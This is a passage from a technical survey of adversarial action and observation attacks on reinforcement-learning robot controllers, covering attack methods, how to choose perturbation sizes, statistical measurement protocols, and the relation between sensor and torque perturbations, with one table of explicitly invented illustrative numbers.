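Nie and colleagues obtained the PPO results from 10 seeds and 100 episodes. They used at least 10 seeds for TD3 but don't give the number of episodes. Their appendix lists ε as 0.15 for Ant and 0.2 for the other three robots, which could be training or test values. A separate table of TD3 results on Walker2d repeats the scores above at ε = 0.2, so 0.2 is the test value in that case, and the values for the other cases are probably test values too.

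The attacks rank in the same order of strength in every row. On HalfCheetah, noise reduces the return by 8 percent and the worst-case critic reduces it by 70 percent. A good search for perturbations can reduce the return more than a higher limit on their size. For TD3 on Walker2d, the worst-case critic lowered the return to 2,492 with ε = 0.1, while uniform noise with ε = 0.4 lowered it only to 3,465.

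Some of the gaps are uncertain. For PPO on Hopper, the attacks using the two critics differ by only 78 points, with standard errors of 388 and 170, so the data don't show which attack is stronger. For PPO on Ant, the gap is 654 points, about 2.2 standard errors if the two averages are independent. The gap is much clearer for TD3 on HalfCheetah.

Nie and colleagues tested an attack they had designed themselves, and they based their defence on the same kind of critic. They did not compare the attack with a separately trained adversary policy. The worst-case critic beat the simpler attacks, but the results don't show how close it came to the best response.

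### Myopic and look-ahead attacks

This line of work began with the 2019 preprint by Lee and colleagues on spatiotemporal attacks, which the AAAI conference published in 2020. The simpler of its two attacks is called myopic. At step *t* it minimises

R(s_t, a_t + δ_t) + R(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1}) + … + R(s_T, a_T), with ‖δ_t‖ ≤ b

The myopic attack includes a shift only in the first action, so, like Min-Q, it assumes that the attack stops after one step. Since the attacker can't differentiate the true future reward, it uses gradient descent on a surrogate. For victims trained with double DQN, a value-based algorithm, the surrogate is the Q-function. For PPO victims, it is the probability that the policy assigns to an action, on the assumption that likely actions earn high rewards.

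The second surrogate is doubtful. PPO policies are usually Gaussian, and a Gaussian's density falls equally fast on both sides of the mean. If the mean is 0.2, the gradient pushes the command up when the policy draws 0.3 and down when it draws 0.1. The random draw therefore decides the direction, regardless of which direction would do more harm, and at the mean the gradient is zero. A critic is a better choice for a tester who has one. Lee and colleagues found that their attacks did more damage to the double-DQN victims than to the PPO victims, and suggest that randomness in PPO's training made its policies more robust. But the attacks on the two kinds of victim used different surrogates, so the PPO attacks may have been weaker.

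The look-ahead attack has a total budget B for a horizon of H steps:

1. It brings a copy of the environment to the current state and runs the victim forward to the end of the horizon.
2. At each simulated step, it computes a proposed shift from the surrogate's gradient.
3. It projects the sequence of lengths of these shifts onto a ball of radius B, which gives every step its own budget.
4. It projects each proposed shift onto a ball whose radius is that step's budget.
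5. It executes the first shift, subtracts its length from B, shortens the horizon by one step and plans again. When the horizon reaches zero, it resets both.

A two-step example shows why timing can matter. Suppose the attacker's shifts to the action can total at most 0.4. At the first step the robot has both feet on the ground, and even a shift of 0.4 does no lasting harm. At the second it lands on one foot, and a shift of 0.3 or more makes it fall. The robot keeps walking if the attacker uses 0.2 at each step, but falls if the attacker saves the whole 0.4 for the second. With an additional limit of ε = 0.2 per step, the attacker could not use more than 0.2 at the second step, so saving would not help.

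The norm used in the first projection determines how much of the budget the attack keeps for later steps. For proposed shifts of lengths 1 and 3, an ℓ1 projection subtracts the same amount, 2.6, from both lengths and replaces negative results with zero. This leaves 0 and 0.4, so the robot falls. An ℓ2 projection multiplies both lengths by the same factor, which gives 0.13 and 0.38. The first shift then uses 0.13 of the 0.4 budget, leaving only 0.27 for the second, and the robot survives.

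On the lunar lander, Lee and colleagues found the opposite. The ℓ1 version concentrated its budget on a few strong interventions and tended to turn off the vertical engine, but the victim could fire it again in time. The ℓ2 version intervened more often and left the victim less time to recover. Saving the budget for a few strong interventions therefore works best when the victim is only briefly vulnerable, while frequent intervention works best when damage accumulates.

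The main comparison used a lander trained with PPO, with a total budget B of 3, 4 or 5 over a horizon H of 5 or 10 steps, and ran ten episodes per attack. The myopic attack had a budget of B/H at every step. With H = 5, only the look-ahead attack succeeded at B = 3, while at B = 5 the myopic attack had a visible effect and the look-ahead attack had a severe one. Attacks were generally weaker with H = 10, because the same budget had to cover twice as many steps. The look-ahead attack was also generally stronger on BipedalWalker, Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, although its advantage levelled off at high budgets.

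Planning may not be the only reason for this advantage. If five steps all look equally promising and B is 3, the look-ahead attack with an ℓ2 projection over time produces shifts of 1.34, 0.83, 0.48, 0.25 and 0.10, while the myopic attack shifts the action by 0.6 at every step. The totals are equal, but the look-ahead attack's largest shift is more than twice as big. According to the published pseudocode, the simulated copy also executes the victim's intended actions, so the plan doesn't account for the states the shifts would lead to. Comparison with a control attack that uses shifts of the same sizes but no planning would show how much the planning contributes. In a test with a fixed ε, the code should limit each shift to ε in addition to limiting the total.

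Planning usually requires a simulator that the attacker can set to the current state. Weng et al. (2020), in *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Control*, instead learned a model of the dynamics from data. On four simulated tasks, including a walker and a humanoid, their attack degraded performance more than attacks without a model. Other attackers learn when to intervene. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, needed to intervene in fewer than five steps per episode on four MuJoCo tasks, which limits the number of interventions but not their size.

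### Vulnerable actuators

Attacks with a shared budget have revealed a weak point in BipedalWalker as well as the lunar lander's vertical engine. In the majority of BipedalWalker episodes, the look-ahead attack of Lee and colleagues shifted the left hip most. For a Gaussian PPO policy, the surrogate's gradient tends to be larger for commands that the policy varies less, so the PPO lander result could partly reflect low variance instead of vulnerability. The double-DQN lander is better evidence that the vertical engine is vulnerable, because the attack used Q-values there and still concentrated on that engine.

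On Ant, the strongest perturbation that Otomo and colleagues found raised the torques in three legs by 33 to 49 percent and left the fourth almost unchanged, which unbalanced the gait. The final population of candidates concentrated on the hip and ankle of the leg that the gait relied on most. Another trained policy might rely on a different leg, so this is a weakness of one gait, not necessarily of the robot's design. Part of the lost return may also come from Ant's penalty on squared torques, which more than doubles for a 45 percent increase in torque if the reward uses the unclipped command.

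A more direct test is to attack one motor at a time with the same ε and compare the losses, recording the control cost separately. This can miss motors that are dangerous only when attacked together, so it helps to test pairs as well.

### Choosing an attack

The best choice depends on what the tester can access and how much computation is available.

| Access | Cost | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Commands only | Almost none | Uniform noise and random corners, as baselines |
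| Simulator that reports returns | Many episodes in advance, almost nothing during the attack | Differential evolution, for constant errors such as a badly calibrated motor |
| State, commands and an existing critic | A short gradient search at every step | Ordinary critic |
| Simulator and the ability to query the victim | A training run for every victim and ε, then a gradient search at every step | Worst-case critic |
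| The same, with more computation | Several training runs | Worst-case critic and trained adversaries |
| Simulator that can be set to any state, and a surrogate | A simulated run over the horizon at every step | Look-ahead attack, if the threat has a total budget over time |

For a developer testing a policy in simulation, the worst-case critic is the strongest starting point here, but the two baselines and the ordinary critic are easy to add. If the ordinary critic clearly does more damage, the worst-case critic needs more training or a better search. An attacker who wants to steer the robot to a chosen place should train an adversary for that goal, because the victim's critic estimates only the victim's return.

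## Choosing epsilon and measuring the loss of return

The same attack can be harmless at one ε and make the robot fall at another. A tester therefore has to justify the chosen ε, and preferably show how the return changes at nearby values.

### Where epsilon should come from

The best source is a measurement of the real actuator. The tester sends the motor commands like those the policy issues, records the torque it delivers, and divides the error by half the motor's range. Suppose a motor has a range of −40 to 40 newton-metres and its error stays below 2 newton-metres in 99.9 percent of the measurements. Then ε is 0.05. (With six such motors and 1,000 steps per episode, about six errors per episode would still exceed the limit.)

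The choice of ε also depends on the form of the error. A badly calibrated motor that delivers 5 percent too much torque is off by 0.05 at full torque but only by 0.01 at one-fifth torque, so an additive ε of 0.05 overstates most of its errors. Ayabe and colleagues multiply each torque by a constant factor, which fits such a motor better. They also mention actuator lag, a delay between the command and the torque. A small ε can't cover lag, because if a policy switches a motor from −1 to 1, a delay of one step causes an error of 2, the width of the whole range. The tester should simulate lag as a delay and leave it out of ε.

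Tessler and colleagues relate action perturbations to abrupt forces, which also correspond roughly to values of ε. A push of 20 newtons acting 0.4 metres from a joint exerts a torque of 8 newton-metres, or ε = 0.2 for the motor above. Large values of ε need this kind of physical evidence. *Adversarial Skill Learning for Robust Manipulation* (2020) uses a disturbance with an amplitude of 0.8 to represent joint motors in bad condition. If commands run from −1 to 1, that disturbance can turn a command of 0.5 into −0.3, and only measurements on a worn motor could show whether this is realistic.

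In a security test, ε should reflect how much a plausible intruder can change the action. If the intruder can send any command to the motors, ε should be 2. A smaller ε makes sense only if some mechanism enforces that limit. For example, a motor drive might accept a calibration offset of up to 5 percent of its full range, which gives ε = 0.1.

A tester who knows neither the actuator error nor the intruder's reach can sweep ε over values such as 0, 0.02, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, adding more values where the return falls most steeply. Readers can then look up the return at the ε that applies to their machine. A short sweep is worthwhile even if the tester has measured ε, because it shows how much margin the policy has.

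### What a single value hides

Nie and colleagues attacked TD3 policies for Walker2d at four strengths. The ordinary policies had an average nominal return of 3,953. The policies in the last column, which Nie and colleagues had trained to withstand action attacks, had a nominal return of 4,725.

| ε | Uniform noise | Random corners | Ordinary critic | Worst-case critic | Worst-case critic, robustly trained victims |
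|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3,947 | 3,835 | 3,576 | 2,492 | 4,099 |
| 0.2 | 3,925 | 3,581 | 1,938 | 740 | 1,172 |
| 0.3 | 3,764 | 2,356 | 960 | 359 | 827 |
| 0.4 | 3,465 | 1,508 | 480 | 95 | 351 |

At ε = 0.1, the robustly trained policies keep 87 percent of their return, while the ordinary policies keep 63 percent. At ε = 0.4, both kinds lose more than 90 percent, so a test at that value alone would suggest that robust training achieved almost nothing.

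A useful summary is the ε at which the return falls below a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 2,000 points and linear interpolation between the measured values, the return under the worst-case critic's attack falls below the threshold at about 0.13 for the ordinary policies and 0.17 for the robustly trained ones. For the ordinary policies, this happens at 0.20 under the ordinary critic's attack and 0.34 under random corners, while under uniform noise the return stays above the threshold even at 0.4. The apparent tolerance of the same policies therefore varies at least threefold with the attack. These figures are rough. The sweep has no standard errors, but in Nie and colleagues' main results, the ordinary policies' scores at ε = 0.2 have standard errors of 238 to 438 points.

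If ε is too large, all the victim policies perform so badly that the test can't be used to compare their robustness. Ayabe and colleagues tested Hopper policies from six training methods, with nominal returns from 1,631 to 3,597. A perturbation they found by search, which changed each torque by up to 30 percent, reduced all six returns to between 282 and 487.

The ranking of victim policies can also reverse as ε grows. Ayabe and colleagues trained HalfCheetah policies with BCQ, which learns from recorded data without controlling the robot. The policy trained on recordings of an expert had a nominal return of 11,414, and one trained on recordings of a less skilled policy had 5,504. Under the perturbation found by search, the expert-trained policy's return fell to 244 and the other's to 3,462.

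### How the loss grows

The lost return can be written exactly as a sum of losses at individual steps. Let V(s) be the return that the victim would collect from state s if nobody disturbed it, and let Q(s, u) be the return if the machine executes *u* now and the attack then stops. At step *t* of an attacked episode, the executed action costs

V(s_t) − Q(s_t, u_t) = V(s_t) − E[r_t + γ · V(s_{t+1})]

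Now multiply each of these costs by γᵗ and add them up over the episode. The first step subtracts γ · V(s₁) and the second adds it back, and the same happens at every later step. What remains is V(s₀), the nominal return, minus the discounted rewards collected under attack:

lost return = E[Σ γᵗ · (V(s_t) − Q(s_t, u_t))] = 1/(1 − γ) · average of (V(s) − Q(s, u))

This is the performance-difference identity. The average is over the states visited under attack, with a state at step *t* weighted by γᵗ. These weights add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is the factor in front. V and Q are both zero after a fall that ends the episode.

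The tilting robot from the previous section provides a check. The tilt loses 0.5 points, and the push one step later loses 396. The total is 0.5 + 0.99 · 396 = 392.5, which equals the nominal return of 400 minus the 7.5 points the robot still collects. An ordinary critic works poorly for picking shifts one at a time, but if its values are accurate, the discounted losses computed from them add up to the full loss over the attacked episode.

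The identity also shows how the loss depends on ε when shifts are small. For a single motor, suppose the victim's command maximises Q. If the command lies inside the range, the slope of Q is zero there, and a shift of ε lowers Q by about kε², where k is half the size of the second derivative. If the command is at a bound, Q may still be rising there. With a slope of g, an inward shift of ε lowers Q by about gε, plus a smaller term from the curvature.

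With γ = 0.99 the factor 1/(1 − γ) is 100. The following example assumes k = 2 for the interior command and g = 0.5 at the bound, in every state:

| ε | Interior: loss per step | Interior: total loss | At a bound: loss per step | At a bound: total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 2 | 0.05 | 5 |
| 0.2 | 0.08 | 8 | 0.10 | 10 |

Doubling ε quadruples the interior loss but doubles the linear term at the bound. With these constants, the loss at the bound is larger for any ε below 0.25. All four totals are small compared with a good walker's discounted return of 400.

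Real victims only approximate this. Training rarely brings the slope to exactly zero, especially in unusual states that only an attack produces, so an adversary can often cause some linear loss in the interior too. Saturation does not always make a victim easier to harm, because clipping blocks outward shifts and the slope at the bound may be small.

Where the slope is zero, the direction of a shift hardly matters, so random noise should do a sizeable fraction of the adversary's damage. With one motor, random corner shifts would lower the return as much as the worst shift. With six motors and the same curvature in every state, the worst shift could lower it at most six times as much as random corners. Yet in Nie and colleagues' sweep, at ε = 0.2, random corners lowered the return by 372 points and the worst-case critic lowered it by 3,213, nearly nine times as much. Even allowing for the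 large standard errors, slopes and falls probably account for much of that gap.

### Where the approximation fails

The identity holds for any ε, but the estimates kε² and gε assume that Q changes smoothly. Contacts break this assumption. If a walker's foot clears the ground by a few millimetres, a shift that lowers the foot by slightly less than this clearance has almost no effect, but a slightly larger shift makes the foot catch on the ground.

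A walker that falls loses all the reward that would have followed. If it collects 4 points a step, a fall after 100 steps loses 0.37 · 400, or about 146 discounted points, which is 73 times the smooth loss of 2 in the table. An attack that removes enough torque also makes recovery from some states impossible. For example, the one-motor system x′ = 1.2x + u can recover from x = 4.5 only if ε is below 0.1.

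Training for nominal return can put a policy close to such an edge. In a small maze task that Nie and colleagues built, the ordinary TD3 policy learned a path that closely follows the wall, where a perturbed action can cause a collision.

In published results, the loss of return sometimes grows smoothly with ε and sometimes jumps suddenly. Ayabe and colleagues attacked the same Ant policies at two strengths, changing each torque by up to 30 or 50 percent. Averaged over three training methods, the loss under random perturbations tripled from 459 to 1,377 points. It would have grown 2.8 times if it were proportional to ε², but two strengths are too few to establish that relationship.

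The loss under random corners rose from 372 points at ε = 0.2 to 1,597 at ε = 0.3 in Nie and colleagues' sweep. This is a 4.3-fold increase, compared with 2.25-fold if loss grew with ε², so there is probably a threshold between 0.2 and 0.3. The worst-case critic had already removed most of the return by ε = 0.2, and its curve flattens afterwards because little return is left to lose. A small loss at one ε therefore cannot be used to predict the loss at twice that value.

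### A measuring protocol

A sound measurement needs the following steps:

1. Train at least five victims from different random seeds and freeze them.
2. Run each victim through the complete attack code with ε = 0, then with uniform noise and random corners at every ε.
3. Train a new adversary for each victim and each ε. Do the same for a worst-case critic.
4. Run several kinds of attack and keep the most damaging one for each victim and ε. Choose it on one set of episodes and score it on another.
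5. Start the scored episodes from the same initial states at every ε, so that differences in the starting position don't obscure the effect of the attack.
6. Record the return, the fall rate, the time of each fall and the average realised shift.

The third step takes a lot of compute, but Lee and colleagues expect their adversaries to work poorly against a substantially retrained victim. The best attack can also change with ε, since small shifts may only slow a robot that larger ones could trip.

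**Victims and episodes.** Returns vary between victims and also between episodes of the same victim. With *n* victims and *m* episodes each, the standard error of the average return is

√(σ_v²/n + σ_e²/(nm))

where σ_v is the standard deviation between victims and σ_e the one between episodes. Suppose σ_v is 300 and σ_e is 1,000. Five victims with 100 episodes each give a standard error of 141 points. Ten times as many episodes reduce it only to 135, while twice as many victims reduce it to 100. A tester who treats the 500 episodes as independent would report about 47, which is far too small.

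When some episodes end in an early fall, few may have a return near the average. Ayabe and colleagues' TD3 hopper had an average return of 3,439 with a standard deviation of 2 without an attack, 2,706 with a standard deviation of 1,130 under random perturbations, and 487 under a perturbation found by search. If a quarter of the randomly perturbed episodes ended in an early fall at about 487 points and the rest were normal, the average would be about 2,700 and the standard deviation about 1,280. These values are close to the reported ones, but only the fall rate could confirm this explanation. HalfCheetah episodes never end early, so the tester should report forward speed instead of a fall rate for them.

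If the return rises with ε by more than chance can explain, the adversary at the larger ε has failed to find the most damaging attack, because every shift allowed at the smaller ε is also allowed at the larger one. Until that adversary is retrained, the tester should report the smaller-ε attack's result at the larger ε if that attack does more damage.

This rule does not apply to noise, which is not chosen to minimise the return. Ayabe and colleagues trained one HalfCheetah policy on data with adversarially altered actions. It walked badly, with a return of 1,737, and random perturbations raised this to 2,840. A flat curve, like the one for Otomo and colleagues' humanoid, is also worth checking.

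### What Robust-Gymnasium tests

Robust-Gymnasium, a benchmark by Gu and colleagues, provides software for part of this protocol. Its action disruptor alters the victim's intended action before passing it to the environment. The random mode adds Gaussian or uniform noise, and the adversarial mode lets any algorithm choose the disturbance. Two other modes change the robot or its surroundings and do not affect the action directly. The tasks come from eleven collections and include walking robots, robot arms and hands, mazes, tasks with safety limits, and teams of controllers that share one body.

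Gu and colleagues' own action tests use only Gaussian noise with a mean of zero:

| Task | Learning methods | Standard deviation of the noise | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | PPO and SAC | 0.1 and 0.15 | Return falls quickly as the noise grows |
| Walker2d with a safety cost | PCRPO and CRPO, two methods for safe learning | 0.15 and 0.3 | CRPO degrades quickly, PCRPO resists better |
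| Ant | PPO | 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, once every 50 steps | Return falls progressively |
| HalfCheetah with two controllers | MAPPO and IPPO, two variants of PPO | 0.1 and 0.15 | Return falls |

Gu and colleagues plot the returns without tabulating them, so readers cannot calculate the exact loss. They used three seeds for single-controller tasks and five for multi-controller tasks. The Ant result should be read with particular caution because the noise affects only 20 of 1,000 steps. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 on so few steps should barely reduce the return, so some of the reported decline may come from differences between training runs.

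Some of these experiments applied noise during training, so they don't measure the same thing as a test-time attack. On HalfCheetah, Gu and colleagues found that noise during testing only was more harmful than noise during both training and testing. In the Walker2d experiment, the noise was present throughout training, and PCRPO scored higher with it than without it. This isn't evidence that the adversary failed, because the noise had changed the victim policy.

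Gaussian noise has no ε because it has no largest value. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 has the same mean square as uniform noise with ε = 0.17, and a standard deviation of 0.15 corresponds to ε = 0.26. With a standard deviation of 0.1, about 16 of the 6,000 draws in a HalfCheetah episode would exceed 0.3 in magnitude. Gu and colleagues call the second parameter of the noise a variance in one place and a standard deviation in another. If 0.1 were a variance, the standard deviation would be 0.32, so anyone reproducing the tests should check the code.

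They call this noise an "attack" in their captions, but it is much weaker than a worst-case attack. In Nie and colleagues' Walker2d sweep, uniform noise with ε = 0.2 lowered the return by 28 points, while the worst-case critic lowered it by 3,213. Gu and colleagues class random attacks as easy and adversarial ones as hard. They demonstrate the adversarial mode with a large language model that chooses disturbances, but apply it only to observations. A tester who wants a worst-case result for actions has to connect a trained adversary or a critic-based attack to the benchmark.

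Mild disturbances may also fail to distinguish robust policies from ordinary ones. *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection* (Glossop, Panerati and colleagues, 2022) found that leading methods not designed for robustness performed about as well as methods that were. Policies that score similarly under one set of disturbances may still differ greatly under a stronger attack.

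### A model results table

**All numbers in this table are invented.** They describe five Walker2d victims, each scored on 100 episodes at every ε. The "worst result" is the average, over victims, of the result under each victim's most damaging attack, with its standard error. It can be lower than the average for any single attack because the most damaging attack may differ between victims. The last two columns also refer to each victim's most damaging attack.

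| ε | Uniform noise | Random corners | Worst-case critic | Trained adversary | Worst result | Falls | Average realised shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,010 | 4,010 | 4,010 | 4,010 | 4,010 ± 90 | 1% | 0 |
| 0.05 | 4,005 | 3,990 | 3,900 | 3,880 | 3,860 ± 95 | 3% | 0.036 |
| 0.10 | 3,990 | 3,950 | 3,640 | 3,420 | 3,390 ± 160 | 14% | 0.071 |
| 0.15 | 3,970 | 3,880 | 1,900 | 2,650 | 1,840 ± 310 | 71% | 0.105 |
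| 0.20 | 3,930 | 3,700 | 1,150 | 2,780 | 1,110 ± 240 | 92% | 0.138 |
| 0.30 | 3,780 | 2,900 | 520 | 610 | 490 ± 60 | 100% | 0.200 |

The victims lose control between ε = 0.10 and 0.15, where the fall rate rises from 14 to 71 percent. The standard error is largest at 0.15 because some victims still walk at that value while others fall. The noise columns alone would suggest that the policies tolerate ε = 0.20 with little trouble.

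Up to ε = 0.10, the loss grows roughly with ε², from 150 to 620 points. If that continued, the loss at ε = 0.15 would be about 1,400 points, but it is actually 2,170.

Under the trained adversary, the victims' return is higher at an epsilon of 0.20 than at 0.15. The 130-point difference could be chance, but the critic-based attack is much more damaging, so the trained adversary needs more training. Without the critic-based attack, the table would have overstated the return at 0.20 by more than 1,500 points.

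The realised shift is about 70 percent of ε throughout, so clipping, or shifts smaller than the limit, removed some, but not most, of the attack's strength. If the motors have a measured error of 0.05, these victims would keep about 96 percent of their return under the strongest attack found, and the error could double without the fall rate exceeding 14 percent. A stronger attack could reduce that margin.

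## Comparing action attacks with observation attacks

An observation attack alters a robot's sensor readings, which can cause the policy to issue a wrong command. Researchers have studied observation attacks more than action attacks, and papers on the two often use perturbation limits of similar size. Comparing these limits requires converting sensor errors to torque errors, and the conversion depends on the policy under attack.

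### The state-adversarial decision process

According to *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025), Zhang and colleagues were the first to define the standard model of an observation attack, the state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP), in 2020. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues, 2021) describes it as an ordinary decision process plus a set B(s) of false observations that the adversary may substitute for the true state s. The victim receives a false observation s̃ from this set and outputs π(s̃). The simulator executes that action in the true state, which the attack does not change.

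Let W(s) be the lowest return to which the adversary can hold the victim from state s. Then

W(s) = min over s̃ in B(s) of E[r(s, π(s̃)) + γ · W(s′)]

The equation for an action attack has the same form, with clip(π(s) + δ) in place of π(s̃). The two attacks therefore differ only in the actions they can cause in each state. Russo and Proutiere (2019), in *Optimal Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Policies*, had already formulated the observation attack as a decision process that the adversary can solve with ordinary reinforcement learning.

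### Why equal limits mean nothing

B(s) usually contains every observation within some distance η of the true one. In Walker2d, a raw η of 0.1 lets the adversary misreport the torso's height by 10 centimetres, each angle by 5.7 degrees and the forward speed by 0.1 metres per second. An ε of 0.1 lets it change each torque by a tenth of the motor's half range. Setting η and ε to the same number doesn't make the two disturbances equally large, likely or hard to bring about.

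Even two observation attacks with the same η may not be comparable. If the code divides each reading by its standard deviation before the attack, η = 0.1 means a tenth of that deviation. For a torso height with a standard deviation of 3 centimetres, that is 3 millimetres, whereas without that step it would be 10 centimetres. Russo and Proutiere needed a limit of at least 0.1 to do major damage to a lunar lander, and they suggest this may be because they had not normalised some of its readings.

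### From a sensor error to a torque error

Suppose the victim is deterministic and has no memory, and its command changes by at most L when its observation changes by one unit. L is called a Lipschitz constant. For any true state s and false observation s̃,

‖π(s̃) − π(s)‖ ≤ L · ‖s̃ − s‖ ≤ L · η

With L = 5 and η = 0.075, the false observation moves the command by at most 0.375. An action adversary with ε = 0.375 can therefore copy any such attack. In each state, it works out which false observation the other adversary would have sent and adds the shift δ = π(s̃) − π(s). The robot then executes the same commands, passes through the same states and collects the same rewards. So the best action attack of radius Lη is at least as damaging as the best observation attack of radius η. This still holds when commands are clipped, because clipping never increases the distance between two commands.

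The constant depends on how many sensors the adversary can alter. If a torque changes by only 0.3 per unit of each of Walker2d's 17 observations, shifting all 17 by 0.075 in the worst direction moves it by 0.38. For a single motor and a single sensor, the effect of η = 0.075 is as follows:

| The motor's command as a function of the reading | Largest change in the command |
|---|---|
| Constant | 0 |
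| Slope of 1 | 0.075 |
| Slope of 5 | 0.375 |
| Slope of 20 | 1.5 |
| Bang-bang, close to the switching point | 2 |
| Bang-bang, far from the switching point | 0 |

The converse fails because the observation adversary can only produce commands that the victim would output for some nearby observation. A policy with a constant output is unaffected by false readings, but a shift in its torques can still make the robot fall. The observation adversary may also be unable to change the action in some directions. If a policy always moves two hip torques by opposite amounts in response to a tilt, a false tilt cannot lower both, but an action adversary can. L measures the policy where it is steepest, so in most states the observation adversary can probably change the action by much less than Lη.

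The one-motor system x′ = 1.2x + u shows how large the difference can be. Its victim commands −1.2x, clipped to between −1 and 1, so L is 1.2 and a sensor error of 1/6 moves the command by at most 0.2. Near the target, this error does the same harm as an action attack with ε = 0.2, since either can hold x at 0.2. At x = 4.5, only the action attack prevents recovery, by driving x past 5, from where the victim can't return. The observation attack can lower the sensor reading to 4.33, but the victim still commands −1 and recovers.

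For random policies, the argument carries over in simple cases. If a Gaussian policy's spread doesn't depend on the observation, a false reading moves only the mean, and an action adversary that knows the random draw can add the same shift. Russo and Proutiere use a more general measure of change, the total variation distance between the victim's action probabilities, and derive a limit on the damage:

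loss of return ≤ 2Lη/(1 − γ) · (R + γ · V)

R is the largest absolute reward, V is the largest nominal return from any state, and L is the change in total variation distance per unit change in observation. For a walker with R = 4, V = 400 and γ = 0.99, the limit is 80,000 · Lη. The walker can lose at most 400 points, so this limit is informative only if Lη is below 0.005.

Russo and Proutiere's formula is even less informative about deterministic policies. Any two different commands have a total variation distance of 1, however close they are, so a deterministic policy that varies smoothly has no finite L in this sense. Russo and Proutiere suggest that the formula may explain why their continuous-control victims were hard to attack, but they trained those victims with DDPG, which produces deterministic policies. Smooth policies may well be safer, but supporting that claim for these victims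 would require measuring distances between actions and assuming that the return varies smoothly with the action.

### Policies with memory

The conversion fails for policies with memory, because a false reading can go on affecting the victim after the adversary has stopped. Suppose a controller multiplies its running total by 0.9 at each step, adds the new reading and outputs the result. A reading that is 0.075 too high initially raises the output by 0.075. If the adversary keeps the error up, the output error grows to 0.143 at the next step and approaches 0.75. A radius based on the response to a single reading is then ten times too small for an action attack to copy the observation attack. A constant that covers the whole history of readings would fix the argument, but it may be enormous for a large recurrent network.

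In *ARB4WM*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) attacked the camera images of four agents from the Dreamer family, which learn a model of their surroundings and carry an internal estimate of the situation from step to step. Across 20 simulated tasks, early or frequent perturbations were especially harmful. Attacks aimed at the agents' internal estimates could do as much damage as attacks aimed directly at the choice of action, so the immediate change in the command is a poor guide to how much an attack harms these agents.

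Memory can also protect a victim policy, since earlier observations help it judge whether a new one is plausible. In Russo and Proutiere's tests on two tasks with discrete actions, a recurrent policy was harder to attack than policies without memory. This is weak evidence, because they trained only one recurrent policy per task.

### What the victim can correct

In their 2020 paper on targeted attacks, Lee and colleagues give a reason to expect action attacks to be weaker than observation attacks. A well-trained victim that still observes its true state tends to supply "a correcting force at the next time step", whereas an adversary with ideal false observations could lead the victim anywhere without resistance. They did not run an observation attack to test this argument.

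The argument assumes that the adversary can falsify the observations as much as it needs to. If it can change them only slightly, the victim keeps most of its ability to correct deviations. In the one-motor system, a sensor that reads 1/6 too low still registers nearly all of any large deviation, and the victim corrects accordingly.

To hold that system at x = 3, an adversary has to change the victim's command from −1 to −0.6. It can shift the torque by 0.4, or make the sensor read 0.5, an error of 2.5. Either way, it has to overcome the victim's correction. Which attack is easier depends on whether it is easier to cause a torque error of 0.4 or a sensor error of 2.5. This is consistent with the conversion above, under which true feedback cannot make the action attack weaker when both attacks can move the command equally far.

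The two kinds of attack still differ in kind, because they place different limits on what a victim could achieve with better training. Suppose a vehicle must pass an obstacle on the left if it is 5 centimetres to the left of the obstacle's centre, and on the right if it is 5 centimetres to the right. With η = 5 centimetres, an observation attack can report "exactly in the centre" in both cases. A policy that steers left at that reading crashes from the right-hand position, and one that steers right crashes from the left-hand position, so neither is best in every state. Under an action attack, the vehicle knows which side it is on and can choose the best response for each position.

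The attacked vehicle now faces a partially observable decision process, in which the current observation no longer determines the state. Russo and Proutiere point out that a deterministic policy without memory is inadequate for such problems. With memory, the vehicle might have used an earlier reading from further away to determine which side it was on.

### Choosing the harmful action first

An observation adversary affects the return only through the victim's action (at least if the victim has no memory), so it can split its task in two. It decides which action would do harm, then looks for an observation that induces it. Russo and Proutiere's equations already contain this split. The value of sending a false observation s̃ is −Q(s, π(s̃)), where Q is the victim's return under the continuing attack. By the chain rule,

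slope of Q in the observation = slope of Q in the action × slope of the action in the observation

An action attack uses only the first factor on the right. The second factor, the steepness of the policy, is zero where the victim's commands are saturated. An observation adversary has no gradient to follow there, even if a weaker torque would make the robot fall according to the critic.

In practice, the critic has to evaluate the action that the false observation induces in the true state. One of the attacks in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* therefore holds the critic's observation fixed while passing the gradient back through the policy. If the critic also received the false observation, the search could settle on readings that look like a bad situation but don't make the victim do anything harmful.

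*Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* turns the split into an attack with two components. The "director", trained by reinforcement learning, proposes a direction in which to change the victim's behaviour. The "actor", which needs no such training, searches for the permitted observation that moves the victim's output as far as possible in that direction. In Walker2d, the director would choose 6 numbers instead of 17. The reduction is far greater for a policy that works from images, since an 84-by-84-pixel image has 7,056 values. In tests on Atari games and simulated robots, this attack did more damage than earlier ones, including an adversary trained directly to output false observations.

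In the method's theory, an adversary loses nothing by always pushing as far as it can in the chosen direction. But the proof assumes a finite number of states and actions, where a push means a change in the victim's action probabilities. With continuous commands, pushing further can do less harm. If a small steering error makes a car hit an obstacle, a larger one might take it past on the other side. A tester who adapts the method to motors should therefore let the director choose the distance as well as the direction.

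The paper also notes that the learned changes in behaviour can be used as an action attack on the same victim. This attack would be valid but possibly weak, because the director has learned to use only the changes that false observations can produce.

Qiaoben and colleagues first train a "deceptive" policy, which controls the robot freely, to minimise return. They then search for observations that bring the victim's output close to that policy's. They train the deceptive policy without considering which actions the victim can be made to take. With a small η, the victim may imitate it only in part, and partly imitating a disastrous manoeuvre may be harmless. Their theoretical advantage over earlier attacks likewise holds only at a suitable noise level.

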